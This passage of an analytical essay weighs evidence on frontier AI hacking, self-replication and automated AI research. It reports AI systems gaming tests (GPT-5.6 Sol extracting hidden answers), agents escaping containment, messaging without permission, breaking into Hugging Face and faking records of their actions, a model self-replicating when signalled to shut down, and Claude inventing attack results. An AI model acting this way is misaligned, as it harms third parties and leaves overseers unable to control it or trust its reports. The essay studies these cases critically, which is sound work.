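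An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper relative of Opus 4.6, identified the flaw by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. Provos, who knew in advance that the flaw was there, then used Opus 4.6 with "some manual steering" to reproduce the crash on a running copy of OpenBSD. This was far from an unaided discovery, but it went further than AISLE's test because the agents traced the problem through the program and the crash confirmed that it was real.

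His later results are more persuasive because nobody knew the answers beforehand. After he improved the system, it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. Opus 4.6 found a flaw in one of them, a piece of media software, although confirming it in the complete program took human guidance. In another, GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download, found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a test that confirmed it. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus.

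Provos's results don't show that any cheap model would be enough, because a smaller model could not operate the system at all. He used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to establish how serious the 18-year-old flaw was, and he did not obtain a complete exploit for it. He also withheld the names of the projects and the details of the flaws until their maintainers could respond, so for now readers have to trust him on his most important results, much as they had to trust Anthropic in April.

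Provos shows that finding old, serious flaws did not require Mythos Preview. He did not run his system with Mythos Preview for comparison, so he doesn't show that older models find such flaws as often, as cheaply or with as few false alarms.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK institute AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack whole networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles, each of which requires breaking into a small, self-contained system. No model could complete any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

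AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

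A few weeks later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the earlier version's result on The Last Ones is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

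If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would succeed at each step about 96% of the time, because 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963. A 60% chance would imply about 98%, so a small improvement at each step can double the completion rate. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would probably not finish once in ten attempts, even though it is not far behind. Being the first to finish is therefore weaker evidence of a sudden leap than it sounds.

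AISI's averages give a reason to doubt that the steps are independent. If the model had a constant 96% chance of completing each step, failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. For the overall average to be 22, the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. This pattern would arise if the model nearly always completed the early steps and then met a few much harder ones. The steps also share a limited token budget, so tokens wasted on one leave fewer for the rest, while something learned early may help with several later steps. The 96% figure is therefore a convenient summary of results on this range, but a poor guide to how the model would do on another network, where there might be more hard steps or they might come sooner.

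### Why even the full simulation is a partial test

Although the model carried out the attack from beginning to end, AISI's range leaves out much of what a real intruder faces. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks common defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

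Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would do better with more, so the result is a lower bound in that respect. But a bigger token budget may be less useful on a network where a long, noisy attack gets the intruder expelled.

Results on defended networks are scarcer, and the ones below come from other models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), from the same month as the Mythos announcement, measured the effect of adding AI defenders to simulated networks. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time when unopposed, and 0% to 55% of the time when the defenders were active. The defenders clearly made a large difference, though some attacks still had a fair chance of success. The strongest attacker was Opus 4.6, so the defenders might have reduced a better attacker's success rate by less, and AI defenders may be weaker or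 stronger than a company's own staff.

Other defences have proved less effective. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading AI systems completed a "non-trivial fraction" of realistic attack tasks, and that some altered their attacks to get past protective software on individual machines. An attacker may also have to evade people watching the network.

A later test by Irregular suggests that a model can get better at attacking without getting much better at evading detection. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 94% for its predecessor, and its success rate at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. But its score on tasks that required evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor. If this pattern holds for other models, rising scores on undefended test networks will increasingly overstate progress against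 monitored ones.

AISI said in the spring that it was building ranges with active defences, but in July 2026 it still described its ranges as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. It has also tried models on a real system, a staging copy of its own research platform, where it found and fixed several genuine problems in two weeks. But AISI's own staff directed the search and wanted it to succeed, so the result is little evidence of how an intruder would fare.

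### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and finds a clear advance in building exploits but an uncertain one in finding flaws.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview arrived about seven months earlier than the trend implied for a model that capable, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval from 1 to 5.

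Two new benchmarks contributed much of the jump. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitGym covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software and allows two hours per flaw.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Were the software's standard protections on? |
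|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: full control of the browser engine | 21 of 41 | 0 of 41 | Yes |
| ExploitGym: working exploit using the intended flaw | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 | No |

University researchers led the work on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. The automatic scoring leaves little room for interpretation because it checks whether the exploit gains the forbidden access. Both benchmarks give the model the flaw, so they provide strong evidence about its ability to exploit a known flaw but don't test whether it can find one.

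The evidence for a jump is stronger than the evidence for the seven-month figure. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. Another large contribution came from SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped create to test attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Epoch says this benchmark has 405 contracts, but the 100% score Epoch uses for Mythos Preview appears to come from an updated version with only 12. The index also includes AISI's network ranges, so it doesn't measure only exploit building. AISI's results also suggest a jump, and they are independent of Anthropic.

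Epoch also explains why some people thought that GPT-5.5 had caught up. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview, and headlines such as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* followed. But Anthropic's partners had received a later, stronger version, also called Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. Scores on several of the benchmarks compared were also close to the maximum, so they could not have shown much of a gap.

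The number of newly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also searching much harder, with help from Anthropic's $100 million in credits. Epoch could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from the extra spending.

Before the Mythos announcement, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later effort with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* attributes that result both to better models and to Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their reports. The increase from 22 to 271 therefore doesn't measure the model's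 improvement alone.

By contrast, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those. This supports Epoch's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But if the earlier tools had found nearly all of curl's flaws, even a much better model would have had few left to find.

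A comparison in Anthropic's technical post keeps the effort closer to constant. Anthropic gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause. In the two mildest categories, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. In the most severe category, complete control of the program's behaviour, Opus 4.6 had none and Mythos Preview had ten. This fits Epoch's conclusion fairly well, since Mythos Preview showed a moderate advantage in finding problems and a larger one in exploiting them. However, this is Anthropic's own private test, and one run may have used far more computation with one model than with the other.

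Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Building an exploit is a good way to check that a flaw is real, so skill at building exploits is connected to skill at avoiding false alarms. If Epoch is right, AISLE's test measured the part of the job where Mythos Preview's lead was smallest, and the test on repaired code came closer to measuring a part where its lead was larger.

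### Calling a capability ordinary is also a claim

Anthropic's examples could not by themselves establish that Mythos Preview was exceptional, because an older model given the same thousand runs might have found the same flaws. Nor could AISLE's examples establish that Mythos Preview's abilities were ordinary, since recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it. The claim that other models can do the same is also a claim of dangerous capability, so it needs the same standard of evidence. A fair comparison has to give every model the same starting point and comparable tools and budgets, require the same result, and count false alarms.

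By that standard, Fort showed that small models can recognise some serious flaws when shown the right code. Provos made a good case that widely available models can find such flaws with expert-built tools. Neither showed that other models could match Mythos Preview at turning flaws into exploits, and the benchmark results are evidence that most could not in spring 2026.

A fairer comparison would test old and new models on the same unfamiliar software with the same amount of money. It would measure how many reports a person must read for each real flaw and how many of those flaws become working attacks. This would be far cheaper than a laboratory trial in biology and could use flaws that no model had seen in training.

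A government that wrongly judges the capability to be ordinary may see no reason to restrict a model that makes attacks much easier. Fort worries about the opposite mistake, that companies will believe only a restricted model can help them and delay using the tools they already have. Attackers could meanwhile use the same tools against them.

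## Self-replication and automated AI research judged from component tests

Self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself, raises the same problem as hacking, because a system can pass a test that leaves out most of the real obstacles. A system able to spread to computers outside its developer's control might be very hard to shut down. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems could already copy themselves. OpenAI and Google had reported that their models, which ranked higher on relevant benchmarks, could not.

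### A copy on the same machine

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, used two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each ran inside an agent program that let it type commands on a computer. The researchers told each model to replicate itself on that computer and then did not intervene. To succeed, the model had to start a copy of both itself and the agent program, and the copy had to work separately from the original. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither ever refused.

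The systems did have to solve some problems themselves. One found that the usual tools for checking network connections were missing and wrote a substitute. Another, in a failed trial, shut down its own model by mistake.

But the agents also had a lot of help. Their starting folder contained the model's weights and the scripts for running it. The computer had eight powerful processors, enough to run two full copies at once. The agent program made the model list what it didn't yet know and plan three steps ahead, and it included a reminder never to give up.

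Pan and colleagues had good reason to choose downloadable models, because a copy of an agent that relies on OpenAI's servers stops working as soon as OpenAI switches the model off. But a model on a company's servers would first have to get its own weights past the company's security, a step that a downloadable model can skip. The result therefore contradicts the findings of OpenAI and Google less directly than the paper suggests.

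Outside a laboratory, a system would also have to earn money and buy or rent processors, which Pan and colleagues left to future work. It would then have to keep running while people tried to find and remove it. In an earlier experiment, a system copied itself to a second computer on a local network, but the researchers had supplied that computer too.

The paper also describes a system that copied itself before it shut down. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to replicate. This is evidence that the system could carry out the instruction, but not that it wanted to survive.

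A follow-up from the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), argues that earlier evaluations tested only subtasks, while the group tested the whole task end to end. The test does cover the whole task if the claim is that a system can copy itself on a suitable computer it already controls. But Pan and colleagues also warn of "an uncontrolled population of AIs", and their test covers only part of that claim.

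### Replication divided into separate abilities

AISI, the UK institute, instead tested the parts of self-replication separately. Its benchmark RepliBench (2025) covers four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running long-term. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The best of the five models AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, or on 9 when only the hardest version of each task counted. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the parts and were improving quickly.

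For these scores, the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if it succeeded at least once. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. This measure is too generous for stealing weights from a company that would respond to the first attempt.

The models had particular trouble passing identity checks and building copies that would last. Pan and colleagues' test required neither, so a system could well copy itself in 9 out of 10 trials and still have little chance of surviving on its own. Another demonstration of copying would add little to the case for danger. The case would be much stronger if a system got past identity checks and kept a copy running for months against opposition.

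AISI later reported that success on its replication tasks had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025, but it still considered real-world success unlikely. Both can be true because the tasks are simplified and separate, and a system that can do each one may still fail to do them in sequence. The rise is good evidence that AI systems are getting better at the individual tasks. But the 60% figure is an average over tasks, so it could rise a lot while systems still lacked one necessary ability.

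### A 52-fold speed-up on one task

The concern about automated AI research is that if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, each generation might help build the next, and progress could become too fast for people to check. Here too, a system can be extremely good at one part of the work without much effect on the work as a whole.

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Yet in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. In its system card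 for Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it found no sustained doubling of overall progress attributable to AI.

One reason both results can hold is that the 52-fold figure measures how much faster one small program runs after Claude has rewritten it, not how much faster research gets done. The figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic itself warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

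Code that people have already optimised has much less room for improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each model started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 for each 1%. The Decoder doesn't name Mythos Preview among the models tested, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Anthropic's exercise. But experts have probably put a lot of work into the code that trains a company's best models, which would make it more like the contest code than the code in Anthropic's exercise.

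Another reason is that optimising code is only part of the job. Suppose, generously, that AI made some share p of research work s times faster and left the rest alone. The overall speed-up would be

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If AI did a fifth of the work 52 times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.24 times faster. If it did half the work at that speed, research would go about 1.96 times faster. A better score on that half would hardly matter, because even an infinite speed-up there would only double the overall speed.

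By spring 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review of that code had become a bottleneck. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey, 130 of its research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because an earlier METR study had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

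### Good engineering and rejected papers

The slow part of research may be deciding what to try and when to give up. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve.

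In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research tasks without a numerical target. They took the main questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to tell when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

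The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing set-ups. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't do any of the research.

Both papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one author gave a 2 and the other a 1. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early approaches, but they tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them too soon. One agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human authors did, but the agents mostly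 responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

If these two questions were a random sample, two failures would tell us very little, because an agent that could answer 78% of such questions would still fail both about 5% of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the count. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the same mistakes recurred when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with different agent software. The failures were therefore probably not bad luck, but this doesn't show how often agents would fail on other kinds of question.

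The study might also understate what agents could do. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and they acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and, as far as confidentiality allowed, the agents' work, so that others could judge it.

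Two runs are enough to support the positive result, that an agent can sometimes do the engineering for a serious research project, but they don't show how reliably it can do so. Whether this ability is enough to speed up AI progress depends on how progress happens. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental work (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that AI already does such work well. If so, agents could speed up the field a great deal without writing good papers of their own. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

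Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Mythos Preview the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. A model that can often improve on a researcher's mistakes is useful, but these results are weak evidence that it could replace a researcher.

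### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR often relies on a general measure called the *time horizon* instead of testing research projects. It records how long skilled people take on each of a set of software tasks and how often a model succeeds at them, then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. In November 2025, for example, METR put it at 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors, both for automating AI research and for replicating out of control.

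In June 2026, METR tried to do the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

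| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

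Measurement is also difficult at this level when models don't cheat. The newsletter Understanding AI noted in April that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

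METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. METR's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the best existing models were well short of full automation.

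That premise was reasonable in June, and the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three figures is closest. Even 270 hours is less than seven working weeks, and the model would fail half the tasks of that length. The tasks are also easier to define than research is. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or penalize mistakes. He is right that success on them is weak evidence for automated research. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for instance, were bad at managing their time and budget, which METR's tasks seldom test. But Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers, because a model that failed all the long tasks would be very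 unlikely to manage harder ones.

METR's reasoning is weaker for detecting a sudden jump in capability, because it assumes that the new model follows the trend, and the tests meant to check this had failed to give a usable answer. The scores METR used instead came from the developer, OpenAI. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

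The cheating doesn't support a simple conclusion about research. When Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol their research question, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, which might explain the difference. One honest run also doesn't show that the model would stay honest on other projects.

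### Measuring the pace of progress itself

As component tests become too easy for models, evaluators have had to look for other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests. Controlled trials have also become harder to run. METR used to compare how fast developers worked with and without AI, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the trials probably missed some of the largest gains.

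Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking what happens inside companies, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital like computing power rather than on staff. METR did something similar at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's account, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

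This may not contradict what Anthropic said in September, though it appears to. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's data also included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimates are close enough that people can accept much the same numbers and still disagree about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

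Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also told readers that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index behind the estimate consists of easily verified tasks, so it may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research and seldom contributes with full autonomy, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. The evidence for acceleration is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that AI systems can do the research by themselves.

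## What attacks outside the test environment add

AISI could not say how Claude Mythos Preview would fare against a well-defended network, because nobody was defending the networks in its tests. An attack on a real organisation can provide some of the missing evidence, since the target has its own staff, defences and mistakes. But most of the public evidence about such attacks comes from the companies whose models carried them out, so its value depends on how much of it others could check.

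### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes this use to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as which data to take.

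Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% share from its records of how the group used Claude. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, too fast for a person to have directed each one. This is good evidence that much of the work was automated, but not of a precise percentage. Anthropic also doesn't explain what the 80 to 90% is a percentage of. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time could be from about 1% to 14%.

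The share also doesn't show how well Claude would have done alone. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Someone had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this need an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A person who does 10% of the work may still be essential if it includes catching the errors.

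Several security researchers were unconvinced. According to the news site CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont complained that the report described off-the-shelf techniques and contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools used or the computers it came from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the announcement "a marketing stunt".

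The missing indicators are a serious weakness, because without them outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the intrusions happened. But publishing them would not have settled how much of the work Claude did. Traces on a victim's computer can show which commands ran, but often not whether a person or a model chose them. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques mainly concerns uplift. A state-sponsored group could perhaps have broken into the same places without Claude, though it might have needed more people. As for marketing, the report presents Claude as powerful, but it also admits that spies got past Claude's safeguards and that Claude invented results.

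SC Media, a trade publication, said that technical indicators, third-party validation and statements from government agencies would corroborate such a claim. In 2026, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* called the campaign "one of the first confirmed cases of its kind", but offered no evidence beyond Anthropic's disclosure. It also describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one skilled person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster but directed every stage. That case supports the claim that AI helps real intruders, but not that it can do most of the work unsupervised.

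### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The evidence about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is much stronger. The company found the intrusion in its own systems before anyone knew whose model was responsible.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it notified law enforcement. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests.

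OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, where they remained active until 19 July. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to check its account. It also disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet.

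Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

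METR did not verify how far the agents had got into either company's systems, or any of the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes every important removal. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. The criticism is fair when applied to what the public knows about OpenAI's systems, but it gives little reason to doubt the attack itself, because Hugging Face has its own records of it.

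The agents' motives are harder to establish. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read their reasoning, found that they already had a way to produce the answers. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI mentions both motives. Someone with only Hugging Face's records would have known what the agents did but probably misunderstood why.

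After getting out of OpenAI's test environment, the agents broke into another company that had its own detection systems, without a person directing them. This goes beyond what AISI's undefended ranges could show, though it doesn't establish that a single agent could have done the same, or that the agents would have succeeded against a better-defended company. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the attack as more a failure of containment than a story about a new kind of attacker, and says that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Better isolation would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's weak isolation explains only how the agents got out, not how they broke into the other company.

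### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during tests run with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

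Six runs led to breaches, four of them at the same organisation. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, so about one run in 23,500 led to a breach. Reports of real attacks rarely include such a denominator, but this one is easy to misread. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", and in most of them Claude may never have tried to attack anything real. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs included an attempt, so the success rate can't be calculated from the review. Six breaches would be a 50% success rate if Claude tried in 12 runs, but 0.1% if it tried in 6,000.

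The figure is more useful as an estimate of how often Anthropic's hacking tests accidentally harmed someone, but even then the six runs are not independent events. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures, including one by OpenAI, to the same problem in one test scenario. Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios, so the two accounts don't fully match. Either way, a shared fault can cause several breaches at once and then none after someone fixes it.

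### What the tests had already indicated

Tests had already shown the technical skills. Two months after detecting the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months, and that it was struck by how quickly such abilities had appeared at scale in real use. By July 2026, exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges had shown that leading models could turn flaws into working attacks and move through a simulated network. The three breaches that Anthropic found required less skill than that, since Claude used only basic techniques. They are more informative about the targets, because nobody noticed the intruder at two real organisations, just as nobody did on AISI's ranges.

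The agents' behaviour as a group was more surprising. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that she had been wrong about the number of agents involved, how much they communicated, what they were trying to achieve, their willingness to put themselves at a disadvantage to help one another, and their efforts to falsify records of their actions. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The examples it saw were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

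A test that scores each agent separately would miss most of this. METR judged that the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the surprises are more about what the agents were inclined to do than what they were able to do, but cooperating also increased their abilities. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a single agent's best score is an upper limit on what many copies could achieve.

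The scores could also be misleading because some tasks were impossible. The test the agents were taking had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that many of the agents there had impossible tasks, which required them to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. Some of the agents stuck on these tasks were helping to break into a real company, yet an evaluator might take failure on such a task as evidence that an agent had reached its limit.

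### Why a success doesn't give a success rate

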